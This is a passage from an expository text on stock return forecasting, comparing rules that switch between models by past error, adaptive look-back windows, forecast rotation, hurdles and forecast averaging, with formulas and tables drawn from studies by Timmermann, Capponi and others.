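The rule meets this standard on all three series. It also scores clearly higher than the average on one series and trivially higher on another, although the average had the lower RMSE on all three. The rule seems to have predicted the direction of returns better than their size, and a study that let an investor trade on the sign alone would have produced more favorable results. Those results would still need to hold after trading costs, which eliminated nearly all of the gain in Sharpe ratio for Cooper and Gulen's real-time investor.

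Results may also depend on the candidate models. Welch and Goyal selected among thousands of overlapping regressions, and their forecasts did far worse than the prevailing mean. Timmermann selected among nine methods of different kinds, and with expanding windows his forecasts were never more than 0.1% behind it. This difference is consistent with selection overfitting, although the two studies also differ in their predictors and forecast horizons. More recent studies include machine-learning models among the candidates. One of these, by Capponi and colleagues, also selects how much past data to use and reports positive R² values for industry portfolios.

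The selection criterion seems to matter less than one might expect. Bossaerts and Hillion tried both in-sample and out-of-sample criteria on the same markets, and neither kind worked. Pesaran and Timmermann succeeded with in-sample criteria, and Welch and Goyal had their worst failures with an out-of-sample one. The criteria may still differ in quality, but any of them will appear to work if nearly every candidate model does, as in Pesaran and Timmermann's data, and none can help if every candidate fails.

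The length of the record may be more important. Timmermann's rule had a higher error with rolling windows than with expanding ones on every series, and on small minus big its RMSE rose from 11.37 to 12.70. Part of the increase comes from the candidate models, whose coefficients are noisier when estimated on ten years of data. But the equal-weighted average of the same forecasts rose only from 11.27 to 11.92. On equally weighted returns, the RMSE rose by 0.96 points for the rule and 0.31 for the average. On value-weighted returns, the two rose by about the same amount. Timmermann shortened the estimation and selection windows together, so it is impossible to tell from his figures how much of the rule's extra error came from choosing on a shorter record.

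## Changing markets and the length of the look-back

A forecaster who switches models can beat the best fixed model only if the models' relative accuracy changes. If one model is always the best, every switch away from it is a mistake. The changes also have to last, because she learns about them only from past errors.

### How long an advantage has to last

The earlier calculations compared the known mean with a useful model that adds a signal to it and has a true R² of 1%. Suppose now that the signal alternates between good spells of $L$ months, when it works as before, and bad spells of $L$ months, when it is unrelated to returns. In the bad spells the model's R² is −1%, because its forecasts still move with the signal. The two candidates therefore have the same MSE over a full cycle. Someone who always knew the current spell would use the model in good spells and the mean in bad ones,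 for an R² of 0.5% over the cycle.

A forecaster with a selection window of $m$ months has to find out from the errors. During the first $m$ months of a new spell, her window mixes errors from both spells. The old errors mislead her at first, the new ones gradually outweigh them, and over these months as a whole she picks the better candidate about half the time. For the rest of the spell she is right with probability $\Phi(0.05\sqrt m)$, as before. If the window is no longer than a spell, the rule's R² in per cent is therefore about

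$$\left(1-\frac{m}{L}\right)\left(\Phi(0.05\sqrt m)-\tfrac12\right)$$

| Length of each spell | 12-month window | 36-month window | 60-month window | 120-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.055% | 0.047% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0.062% | 0.083% | 0.075% | 0 |
| 30 years | 0.066% | 0.106% | 0.126% | 0.139% |

The rule gains nothing when the look-back window is as long as the spell, and it does best when the window is about a third of that length. With ten-year spells, it beats both fixed models but captures only about a sixth of the possible gain.

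A fixed average of the two forecasts does much better than switching. It uses half the signal, so its R² is 0.75% in good spells and −0.25% in bad ones, or 0.25% overall. In this example, each spell would have to last more than a century for switching to match the average.

Larger swings in accuracy are easier to detect. If the R² alternated between 4% and −4%, the average monthly loss difference would be twice as large relative to its noise. But other investors would also find such a signal sooner.

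### Successful methods attract imitators

Timmermann argues that once investors learn to exploit a predictable pattern in returns, their trading removes it. This implies that a successful forecasting method will become widely used and then stop working. How quickly this happens depends partly on the strength of the signal, because investors have trouble identifying a weak one.

Other investors can compile the same error record as the forecaster. If she can identify a model's advantage in three years, so can they, and their imitation makes its good spell more likely to end. The alternating example had no such effect, so the recent winner is a worse choice in real markets than it was there. It doesn't follow that she should bet against the winner, since a method that has stopped predicting returns doesn't help her forecast them in either direction.

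The argument applies only to predictable returns that amount to a profit opportunity. If stocks have high expected returns in recessions because investors demand more compensation for risk, publicity won't remove the pattern. Timmermann reasons that when a method works for a long time, either investors have ignored it, which he finds unlikely, or it predicts such a risk premium. A method can also become useful again when similar conditions recur, as may have happened with the oil price shocks around 1974, 1979 and 2005.

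Timmermann's examples of methods that faded include technical trading rules, which use patterns in past prices to decide when to buy or sell. A 1992 study reported that a range of these rules had performed very well, but a later study by Timmermann and two co-authors found that the advantage disappeared in the years after publication. In his own tests, every method except the prevailing mean predicted the sign of small-minus-big returns in the 1970s. He found no evidence that the sign was predictable after 1981, when researchers reported that small companies had earned unusually high returns.

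Data snooping could also explain both episodes, as Timmermann acknowledges for the trading rules. If researchers publish the luckiest of many results, those results will fade whether or not anyone trades on them. McLean and Pontiff's estimates help to separate the two explanations. The decline in returns was more than twice as large after publication as in the years just before it, when few investors could have read about the predictors. The further decline is consistent with imitation. But much of the return survived, so a forecaster who adopts a method late may still gain something.

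### Does past accuracy persist?

In 2006, Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann ranked many forecasting models for economic variables in the G7 countries by past accuracy, then checked whether the rankings held up later. The best models tended to stay among the best, and the worst among the worst. Yet Zhu and Timmermann (2021), in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, cite the same study for the point that past performance is frequently a poor guide to future performance. Both descriptions can be right if the models in between kept changing places. Persistence in forecasting output or inflation is weak evidence about returns, because investors can't trade it away as they can with returns.

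Timmermann plotted each model's R² for returns over the previous 36 months. The factor-augmented autoregression seemed to predict the value-weighted US portfolio in 1974–76 and again in 1983–87. The two-layer neural network seemed to predict it in 1982–85 and perhaps briefly in 2000. Otherwise, neither predicted much. These spells lasted two to five years. By the formula above, that is too short for a selection rule to gain much unless the predictability is strong.

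Some of the spells may be due to chance. For a model whose forecasts vary as much as the useful model's, the R² measured over 36 months has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, and consecutive windows share nearly all their months. One lucky year can therefore look like a three-year spell. Both models' R² rose from 1980 to 1985, but neither rise independently confirms the other, because both models were measured against the prevailing mean and both R² values rise when that benchmark forecasts badly.

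Capponi and colleagues compared three models for 17 US industry portfolios in each year from 1990 to 2016. One was a linear model fitted to the last 64 months. The other two were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest was fitted to the same 64 months and the other to all past data. Around the period's three recessions, the linear model beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries. In 1994, 1996, 2003 and some other years, the 64-month forest beat the full-history forest in at least half of the industries.

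The ranking changed from year to year, but it would also change if the models were equally good. Winning in half of the industries is what we would expect by chance, and because industries move together, one lucky month can decide many of the 17 comparisons. The recession result is more interesting because it has an economic explanation, which is that old data are a poor guide after a sudden shock, but it rests on three episodes.

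### Predicting which model will do better

Recent errors are only one kind of evidence about which model to use next. Zhu and Timmermann develop Giacomini and White's suggestion of regressing past loss differences on a variable $z_t$ that the forecaster observes when she makes the forecast:

$$d_{t+1} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 z_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ is the squared error of forecast 1 minus that of forecast 2. The forecaster uses forecast 2 if the fitted value for next period is positive and forecast 1 otherwise. This rule is called dynamic rotation. The ordinary switching rule is the special case without $z_t$, since a regression on a constant alone gives the average loss difference over the window.

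Suppose forecast 1 is the mean and forecast 2 adds $\beta x_t$, where $x_t$ is a predictor with a mean of zero. If $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the return that $x_t$ doesn't explain, then apart from estimation error

$$d_{t+1} = \beta^2x_t^2 + 2\beta x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The first term is never negative and reflects the larger model's average advantage. The mean can be the better choice today only if $z_t$ predicts a second term negative enough to outweigh the first. So $z_t$ has to predict the product $x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which is positive when the surprise has the same sign as the predictor, but it doesn't have to predict returns. For example, unemployment might predict when the dividend yield is reliable even if it doesn't predict whether stocks will rise.

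Zhu and Timmermann prove that if the correlation between $z_t$ and $x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is large enough relative to $\beta$, rotation beats both fixed forecasts in large samples by at least an amount proportional to the size of $\beta$ times that correlation. Otherwise, one forecast is better almost all the time, and the forecaster gains little by rotating. Zhu and Timmermann describe some of their assumptions as quite restrictive, and a forecaster can't easily test them in practice.

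If $z_t$ predicts $x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$, then the product $x_tz_t$ predicts returns, and the forecaster could add it to the regression instead of rotating between models. Zhu and Timmermann note that she may not know which predictors underlie a forecast, such as one from a survey of analysts, and that extra coefficients add estimation error. In one set of their simulations, adding the product gave a lower MSE than rotation when $z_t$ was very informative and a slightly higher MSE when it was weakly informative.

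They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting, with 100 observations to fit the models, 100 to fit the regression of loss differences and 200 to evaluate the forecasts. The next table gives their settings as true R² values and correlations, and shows how rotation changed the MSE compared with a forecast of the known mean and with the regression on $x_t$.

| Correlation of $z_t$ with $x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$ | True R² 2.9%, against mean | True R² 2.9%, against regression | True R² 0.3%, against mean | True R² 0.3%, against regression |
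|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −8.8% | −7.0% | −2.7% | −3.4% |
| 0.19 | −2.9% | −0.9% | −0.3% | −1.0% |
| 0.06 | −1.4% | +0.5% | +0.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.006 | −1.3% | +0.7% | +0.4% | −0.3% |

Rotation beats both fixed choices when the correlation is 0.19 and loses to one of them when it is 0.06. In this simulation, a correlation of 0.19 means that $x_tz_t$ would explain 3.6% of the variation in the surprises, about seven times what a good monthly return predictor explains. But even with a weak variable, rotation never does much worse than the better fixed choice, which Zhu and Timmermann consider one of its attractions.

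For inflation, they switched between the US Federal Reserve's forecasts and the average forecast from a survey of professionals, from 1968 to 2014. The most useful $z_t$ was the average loss difference over the last four quarters, which suggests that relative accuracy did persist. Measured against inflation figures as revised up to 2020, rotation had an MSE 13% to 20% below that of the Federal Reserve, the more accurate of the two. But a forecaster at the time could not have judged past errors by those figures, because they include later revisions. With figures published two quarters after the period being forecast, rotation was 4% worse than the Federal Reserve one quarter ahead, 1% worse two quarters ahead, and about 7% better three and four quarters ahead.

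Rotation worked less well for stock returns. Zhu and Timmermann forecast the quarterly excess return on the S&P 500 from 1967 to 2019, using 20 years of data to fit the models and 20 years of forecasts to fit the regression of loss differences. They tested 17 predictors one at a time, and the predictive regression had a higher MSE than the mean for 16 of them. Rotating between the regression and the mean according to a measure of unemployment beat the regression for 10 predictors but beat the mean for only three.

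### Noisy short windows and stale long ones

The trade-off between noisy short selection windows and stale long ones also arises, in a similar form, with estimation windows. Pesaran and Timmermann analyzed it in their 2007 article *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They showed that after a sudden change, or break, a forecaster should weigh the bias from including older data against the noise from leaving them out. It can be right to include data from before the break even when the forecaster knows when it occurred.

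The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose the true average changed by $\delta$ and there have been $n$ months since. Each month's value has noise with standard deviation $v$. Adding the last $k$ months from before the break reduces the expected squared error of the estimate if

$$\frac{\delta^2}{v^2} < \frac1n+\frac1k$$

When the useful model's signal stops working, the average loss difference falls from 1% of the return variance to −1%, so $\delta$ is 2%. The monthly standard deviation $v$ is about 20%, which makes the left side 0.01. During the first 100 months after the break, adding any amount of data from the period when the signal worked makes the estimate of the loss difference more accurate.

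Including older errors can improve the estimate of the gap between two models and still make the choice between them less accurate. The choice depends only on the sign of the estimate, and the older errors favor the wrong model. With 36 months of new errors, the forecaster picks the better model 62% of the time. Adding the last 12 months of the worse model's good spell lowers this to 57%.

The best estimation window also depends on the model. Capponi and colleagues derive an upper limit on a model's prediction error with three parts: error because the model is too simple to fit the truth, error from estimation noise, and error from change within the window. A flexible model reduces the first part but needs more data to control the second, and more data means older data. In one of their examples, if the market changes 100 times more slowly, the best window for a linear model becomes 10 times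 longer and that for a flexible model about 16 times longer. A flexible model suits a stable market, but a simple one can be better when conditions change quickly, which is one reason to expect the ranking of models to vary.

### Letting the data set the look-back

A forecaster doesn't know when the last break happened or how large it was. Capponi and colleagues propose a method, Adaptive Tournament Model Selection (ATOMS), that uses the data to choose the selection window separately for each pair of candidate models. It builds on a procedure that Han, Huang and Wang published in 2024.

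The method compares models on validation data, which are past days not used to fit them. For two candidate models, it computes the difference in loss on each validation day and averages it over the last $\ell$ months, for every possible $\ell$. This average is written $\hat\Delta_\ell$, and positive values favor model 2. Comparing models in pairs helps because a turbulent day raises both squared errors, and much of that shared increase cancels in the difference.

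The next step is to estimate the cost of limited data, which is a margin of error for $\hat\Delta_\ell$:

$$\hat\psi_\ell = \hat v_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{B_\ell}}+\frac{8M'\ln(2/\delta)}{3(B_\ell-1)}$$

Here $B_\ell$ is the number of validation days in the window, $\hat v_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the loss differences, and $\delta$ is now a small probability that sets how conservative the margin is. The second term, which depends on a constant $M'$, protects against extreme days.

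The cost of stale data is harder to estimate because nobody observes today's true gap. The method compares the average over $\ell$ months with the average over every shorter window $i$ and subtracts both margins of error:

$$\hat\phi_\ell = \max_{i\le\ell}\Big(|\hat\Delta_\ell-\hat\Delta_i|-\hat\psi_\ell-\hat\psi_i\Big)_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, so the estimate is zero if noise could account for the whole disagreement between two windows. The method treats any disagreement beyond that as a sign that the gap has changed. It then uses the window with the smallest sum $\hat\phi_\ell+\hat\psi_\ell$ and picks model 2 if $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is positive for that window.

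The constructed example below allows only two windows. Figures are in per cent of the return variance.

| | Window | Average loss difference | Cost of limited data | Cost of stale data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent change | 12 months | −6.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| | 60 months | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Small recent change | 12 months | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| | 60 months | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

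In the first case the averages differ by 8 points, more than the 4.3 the margins allow for, so the method uses the last 12 months and picks model 1. In the second case they differ by 4 points, which noise could explain, so it uses 60 months and picks model 2.

With many candidates, Capponi and colleagues run a tournament. They draw one candidate at random and compare it with all the others. They then repeat the process among those that beat it, until they draw a candidate that no other candidate beats, which is the winner. This takes far fewer comparisons than testing every pair, because the expected number grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

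They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\lesssim\min_\lambda\mathcal E(f_\lambda)+M^2\ln\frac{\Lambda t}{\delta}\,\min_\ell\left\{\max_{t-\ell\le\tau<t}\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)+\frac1{B_\ell}\right\}$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is a model's MSE minus that of the best possible forecast, $\Lambda$ is the number of candidates, $t$ is the current month, and $M$ limits the size of returns and forecasts. $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much the data's distribution in a past month $\tau$ differs from today's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In words, the chosen model is nearly as good as the best candidate, and the shortfall is about as large as if the forecaster had known the best look-back in advance.

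The guarantee holds however the market changes, but it is too loose to be useful for differences in accuracy of the size that matter for returns. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. Even if that constant is one and the market never changes, the allowed shortfall is large. With 168 candidates, 350 months of data, about four validation days a month and daily returns that never exceed 11%, the shortfall allowed at 90% confidence is roughly the variance of a daily return with a standard deviation of 1%, so a forecast of zero would do as well. The proof also assumes that the data are independent over time, although an extension covers some kinds of dependence.

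### The test on industry portfolios

Capponi and colleagues tested the method on the 17 industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. They used random forests and three kinds of linear model that shrink their coefficients. They fitted each with several settings and six estimation windows, from one month to all history, giving up to 168 candidates. The competing methods used the same candidates but a fixed selection window. R² is measured against a forecast of zero and averaged over industries. The last column is for a portfolio built by weighing forecast returns against risk.

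| Selection window | R², full period | R², June–Oct 1990 | R², May–Oct 2001 | R², Nov 2007–June 2009 | Monthly Sharpe ratio, full period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the data | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.333 |
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 | 0.239 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 | 0.295 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.303 |

The adaptive window had the highest R² over the full period and in each recession. Cross-validation on the last 36 months had an R² of 0.035, and a model that switches between two market states had −0.026. Among the fixed windows, the shortest was best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–09. Over the full period, though, using all history was nearly twice as good as using 32 months, which may be the most useful result for a forecaster who wants a simple rule.

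The method's lead over using all history is 0.006, or 14% of 0.043, which lowers the RMSE by only 0.3%. In the two later recessions, its lead over the best fixed window was 0.002. The large gain came in 1990. Capponi and colleagues say the method then discounted data from before the oil shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

The stock market crash of October 1987 is another possible explanation. The data begin in September 1987, so in the summer of 1990 "all history" meant about three years, and the 128-month window covered the same months. The fixed 32-month window left out only the oldest one to five months, which from July 1990 included the crash. It may have done better than the longer windows because it dropped the crash, and the adaptive method may have gained in the same way. Dropping an extreme month is sensible, but a gain from doing so would be little evidence of tracking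 a new economic regime.

The size of the margins also suggests that the method rarely shortens its window in calm markets. With the settings used in the test, the first term of $\hat\psi$ for a 32-month window is about 4% of the return variance when two candidates differ as much as the useful model and the mean. If the daily standard deviation is 1%, the second term is about 60% of the return variance. The method chooses a short window over a long one only if their averages differ by more than twice the short window's margin. It can react when a candidate fails badly or the market becomes very volatile, but not when a model's R² slips from 1% to −1%.

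The portfolio results are less clear than they appear from the Sharpe ratios in the table. Capponi and colleagues also tested a portfolio that buys each industry with a positive forecast and shorts the others, all in equal amounts. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.359 with the adaptive window and between 0.351 and 0.354 with the fixed ones, so the choice of window hardly mattered for an investor who used only the sign of each forecast.

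Trading costs are close to zero in both tests. Each dollar traded is charged an annual cost of 0.04% divided by 252 trading days, or about 1.6 cents per $10,000. The risk-weighted portfolio trades about 12 times its own size every month. At the 0.1% per trade that Cooper and Gulen assumed, this would cost about 1.2% a month. The adaptive method traded less than the fixed windows, so realistic costs would increase its lead but might leave none of the portfolios profitable.

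### What the design leaves open

The adaptive method still beats using all history when the benchmark is the sample mean instead of zero, by 0.041 to 0.034, so the choice of zero doesn't explain the ranking.

A more serious question is whether the selection step measures how well a model forecasts future months. In each past month, Capponi and colleagues randomly assign 80% of the trading days to fitting the models and the other 20% to comparing them. They repeat this 20 times and average the results. All these days come before the month being forecast, so the random split doesn't leak the outcome. But a model may be tested on a Tuesday after being fitted to the Monday and Wednesday of the same week. Some predictors also keep one value for a whole month. A flexible model can use that value to identify the month and learn its average return, which helps on the days used for comparison but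 not in the next month.

The switching rule uses a different record, made up of forecasts that each relied only on earlier data. The test therefore doesn't show how an adaptive window would perform on such a record. The window might do better there, since the selection step would measure the skill that the forecaster needs.

The timing of the predictors matters even more. Fifteen of the 129 predictors are monthly series, ten of them portfolio returns, and Capponi and colleagues assign each monthly value to every trading day in that month. Unless they first shifted these series by a month, a forecast for the 3rd of March would use returns through the 31st. They describe lags for the industry returns and three standard risk factors, but not for the monthly series or the 94 daily portfolio returns that make up most of the list. An R² of 0.049 is high enough to make this worth checking. Using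 future returns would raise the scores of the fixed windows too, so it wouldn't by itself explain the adaptive method's lead, but the methods would then have been compared on a much easier problem than forecasting.

Capponi and colleagues report no significance test for the lead of 0.006. They show that the lead remains when they double or halve $M'$, and that it isn't confined to a few industries. Neither check replaces a test, because the 17 industries share the same market shocks and a few volatile months could account for much of the difference.

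The comparison also omits most of the fixed choices that would show whether switching was worthwhile, including the prevailing mean as a forecast, one candidate kept throughout, and an equal-weighted average of all the candidates. All three fixed-window alternatives reselect a model every month, so the test compares ways of switching. In the alternating example at the start of this section, switching failed to beat the equal-weighted average.

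## Averaging, thresholds and gradual weights in place of one winner

The switching rule puts all its weight on one model, however narrow that model's lead. A forecaster can make the rule less abrupt by requiring stronger evidence before leaving the prevailing mean, averaging all the forecasts, or letting each model's weight change gradually with its record.

### A hurdle for leaving the prevailing mean

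Timmermann proposed a rule that never adopts a single candidate's forecast, because he thought past errors too noisy to identify the best one. The candidates only help to detect periods when returns are predictable. Each month he computes the out-of-sample R² of every candidate over the last $m$ months, $\hat R^2_{j,t}$, and that of their equal-weighted average, $\hat R^2_{\bar f,t}$. With a hurdle $h$, the forecast is

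$$f_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\bar f_{t+1} & \text{if } \max_j \hat R^2_{j,t}>h \text{ and } \hat R^2_{\bar f,t}>0\\ \bar r_{t+1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar f_{t+1}$ is the equal-weighted average and $\bar r_{t+1}$ the prevailing mean. He tested 20 versions on the value-weighted US portfolio. The table converts his RMSEs into R² against the prevailing mean. The evaluation starts when the first selection window is full, so it runs from mid-1971 for the 18-month window and from 1980 for the 120-month window.

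| Selection window | Hurdle 0 | Hurdle 1% | Hurdle 2% | Hurdle 5% | Hurdle 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.54% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| 36 months | 0.55% | 0.51% | 0.34% | 0.86% | 0.35% |
| 60 months | −0.08% | −0.12% | −0.32% | 0.31% | −0.14% |
| 120 months | 0.45% | 0.44% | 0.54% | −0.12% | 0 |

Fourteen versions beat the prevailing mean, five did worse, and the remaining one tied because no candidate reached an R² of 10% over ten years. Oddly, the 60-month window mostly fails while shorter and longer ones work, and chance is the most likely reason.

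A low hurdle causes more false alarms, in which the forecaster sees predictability where there is none, while a high hurdle makes her miss predictability that exists. The worthless and useful models from the earlier calculations show how hard it is to avoid both mistakes. The table assumes a 36-month window and eight independent worthless candidates.

| Hurdle | At least one of eight worthless candidates clears it | A candidate with a true R² of 1% clears it |
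|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 62% |
| 2% | 80% | 38% |
| 5% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

No hurdle separates the two cases. Real candidates tend to do well or badly together, and Timmermann's candidates cleared a hurdle of zero in only 57% of months with this window. The choice of forecast after an alarm gives better protection. If the alarm is false, adopting the winner adds squared error equal to 1% of the return variance, while adopting the average of the eight worthless forecasts and the mean adds only about 0.1%.

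Timmermann compared the results with 1,000 simulated sets of forecasts that were as variable and persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns. Of the 16 versions with a hurdle of 5% or less, 15 passed this test at the 5% level. But three of those 15 had a higher error than the prevailing mean, so passing shows only that the forecasts contained some information about returns.

The hurdle may have done more harm than good. Timmermann's results by decade imply that using the equal-weighted average every month from 1980 to 2005 would have given an RMSE of about 15.37, or an R² of about 1%. The best version with a 120-month window had an RMSE of 15.41 over the same years.

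### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, so that their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero, and both errors have variance $\sigma^2$. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the error of the average forecast has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. The errors of return forecasts are almost perfectly correlated, because every forecast misses the same surprises, so averaging reduces the variance only slightly, but even a small reduction is valuable. Suppose two unrelated signals each explain 0.5% of the variance of returns, and each model uses one of them. The models' errors then have a correlation of 0.995, yet the average of the two forecasts has an R² of 0.75%,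 compared with 0.5% for either model alone.

For any number $N$ of forecasts, and in any month, it is also true that

$$(r-\bar f)^2=\frac1N\sum_j (r-f_j)^2-\frac1N\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2$$

The average forecast's squared error equals the candidates' average squared error minus a measure of how much their forecasts disagree. So the average forecast never does worse than the candidates do on average. It beats the best candidate only if the disagreement is larger than the gap between the candidates' average squared error and the best candidate's squared error.

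Averaging is therefore a poor choice when one candidate is far better than the rest, or when many candidates share the same fault. The next table gives the true R² of an equal-weighted average and of the switching rule with a 60-month window. The useful model has a true R² of 1% and each worthless model has −1%.

| Candidates | Equal-weighted average | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and useful model | 0.75% | 0.65% |
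| Useful model and twenty unrelated worthless ones | 0.05% | −0.7% |
| Useful model and twenty copies of one worthless model | −0.8% | 0.4% |

In the first case, the rule needs a selection window of about 15 years to match the average. With a 60-month window, it would match the average only if the useful model had a true R² of about 3%, six times that of a good monthly predictor. In the second case, the worthless forecasts mostly cancel out, but they also dilute the useful signal to almost nothing. In the third, they can't cancel, and the rule does better because it has only two different forecasts to tell apart.

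Before averaging, a forecaster should remove near-duplicates and candidates she has good reason to think are bad. Holt smoothing, one of Timmermann's nine methods, extrapolates recent trends. With rolling windows, it had the highest RMSE of the nine on all three return series. On value-weighted returns, its RMSE was 18.36, compared with 15.93 for the prevailing mean. The equal-weighted average included it every month.

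### Averages of stock return forecasts

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*. In response to Welch and Goyal's finding that individual predictors fail to beat the historical average consistently, they ran a separate regression on each predictor and combined the forecasts. The combined forecast beat the historical average consistently over time, by a margin that was statistically significant and large enough to matter to an investor. Rapach and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which model is right and to the instability of each model.

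Aiolfi and Favero averaged all 512 of their regressions, and also averaged only those with the best in-sample fit, from the top 1% to the top 90%. In the 1980s, the average of the top 40% to 70% predicted the sign of returns correctly in 64% of months, compared with 57% for the single best-fitting regression and 62% for the average of all 512.

Averaging did not help in the 1990s, when the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the top 30% against the single best regression was 1.85 (positive values mean that the single regression was more accurate). The statistics for the three earlier decades were −1.03, −0.58 and −1.43, so the four nearly cancel. The reported full-sample statistic of −6.37 doesn't fit these decade results, and the same problem arises for the average of all the regressions. Aiolfi and Favero also found that the ranking by in-sample fit did not match the ranking by later accuracy,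 which is a reason not to base weights on fit.

An average over all combinations gives most of its weight to medium-sized regressions, simply because there are more of them. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2012), in *Complete Subset Regressions*, let the forecaster control the size. With $K$ predictors, she picks a number $k$, runs every regression that contains exactly $k$ of them and averages the forecasts:

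$$\hat f_{t+1}=\binom{K}{k}^{-1}\sum_{i}\hat f^{(i)}_{t+1}$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the average of single-predictor regressions that Rapach and colleagues used, and $k=K$ gives one regression with all the predictors. Each predictor appears in a fraction $k/K$ of the regressions, so if the predictors are uncorrelated, the average forecast uses $k/K$ of each one's full coefficient. With two predictors out of twelve, that is one sixth. An average over all possible combinations uses one half. A smaller $k$ keeps the forecast closer to the prevailing mean, which limits the damage from badly estimated coefficients but also weakens any real signal.

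Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US excess returns from 1965 to 2010, with twelve predictors. Averaged forecasts from two-predictor or three-predictor regressions had an out-of-sample R² of around 4%, about one percentage point more than averaged forecasts from single-predictor regressions. The best predictor used alone reached 2.28%, and seven of the twelve had a negative R² when used alone. The R² of the averaged forecasts stayed positive with up to six predictors per regression but fell below −10% with eleven or twelve.

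Nobody in 1965 knew that two or three predictors would work best, so Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings in real time, picking the option with the best record so far each quarter. Choosing among single predictors this way is the switching rule with an expanding record, and it had a negative R². The R² was 1.5% when they chose among values of $k$ instead. They always ended up with two or three, and an investor would have gained the equivalent of more than one percentage point a year over using the prevailing mean.

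Choosing by past error therefore did much better when every option was an average. The options differed less, so a wrong choice did less harm. Wrong choices can explain little of the gap between 1.5% and 4%, since the procedure only ever picked two or three predictors. The real-time test needs past errors to start from, so it probably covers a later period, in which returns were harder to predict.

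### The cost of estimating the weights

To give the better of two forecasts a larger weight, the forecaster has to estimate how much larger it should be. Let $w^*$ be the best possible weight on the first forecast, and let $D$ be the average squared gap between the two. Using equal weights adds $D(w^*-\tfrac12)^2$ to the MSE. Estimating $w^*$ by least squares on $m$ months adds about $\sigma^2/m$, as estimating any other coefficient would.

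For the known mean and the useful model, $D$ is $0.01\sigma^2$ and the best weight on the useful model is one, so equal weights add only $0.0025\sigma^2$. The estimated weight needs 400 months of data to do better. The same problem affected the combining weight that Welch and Goyal re-estimated each month.

Elliott and colleagues also replaced equal weights within each group with weights based on BIC. BIC penalizes regressions of the same size equally, so the best-fitting ones got the most weight. The R² improved slightly for some values of $k$ but was very similar overall.

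### Weights that change gradually

One simple compromise is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its discounted past squared error:

$$w_{j,t}=\frac{1/D_{j,t}}{\sum_i 1/D_{i,t}},\qquad D_{j,t}=\sum_{s\le t}\theta^{\,t-s}(r_s-f_{j,s})^2$$

A discount factor $\theta$ of 1 counts all months equally, and a lower $\theta$ counts recent months more. This formula gives the weights without a regression.

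Another formula uses exponential weights:

$$w_{j,t}\propto\exp\!\Big(-\eta\sum_{s\le t}\alpha^{\,t-s}(r_s-f_{j,s})^2\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to past errors, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\theta$. With $\eta=0$ the weights are equal. As $\eta$ grows, more weight goes to the candidate with the lowest total, and in the limit the formula becomes the switching rule. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how probable it makes the observed returns. If the errors are normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$, this is the same as setting $\eta=1/(2\sigma^2)$ and $\alpha=1$.

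The hypothetical example below compares the methods when one candidate has a narrow lead. Candidate A forecasts 1.2% and candidate B forecasts 0.2%, both this month and next. The selection window is 36 months, with no discounting inside it, and $\sigma^2$ is 25. The return is −4%, and both candidates had a squared error of 25 in the month that drops out of the window.

| | Before the month | After the month |
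|---|---|---|
| Trailing MSE, A | 24.90 | 24.96 |
| Trailing MSE, B | 25.00 | 24.80 |
| Forecast, switching rule | 1.20% | 0.20% |
| Forecast, inverse MSE | 0.701% | 0.698% |
| Forecast, exponential weights | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The switching rule changes its forecast by one point because of one ordinary month. The inverse-MSE forecast hardly moves, since the weight on A falls only from 50.1% to 49.8%. An investor who trades on the inverse-MSE forecast instead of the switching forecast would save most of the trading costs.

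Inverse-MSE weights give little protection against bad candidates for the same reason. A model with an MSE of 30 is very poor by the standards of return prediction, but it still gets 45% of the weight when combined with a model whose MSE is 25. Exponential weights would cut its share to about 0.2% after 60 months of errors at those levels. Shifting weight that quickly is a weakness when the difference between the models' records is due to luck.

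### Dynamic model averaging

Dynamic model averaging uses the Bayesian weights with $\alpha$ below one, so that the weights can shift when a different model starts to work better. In monthly data, performance a year ago counts 89% as much as last month's with $\alpha=0.99$, but only 28% as much with $\alpha=0.90$ (Byrne and Fu, 2016, *Stock Return Prediction with Fully Flexible Models and Coefficients*).

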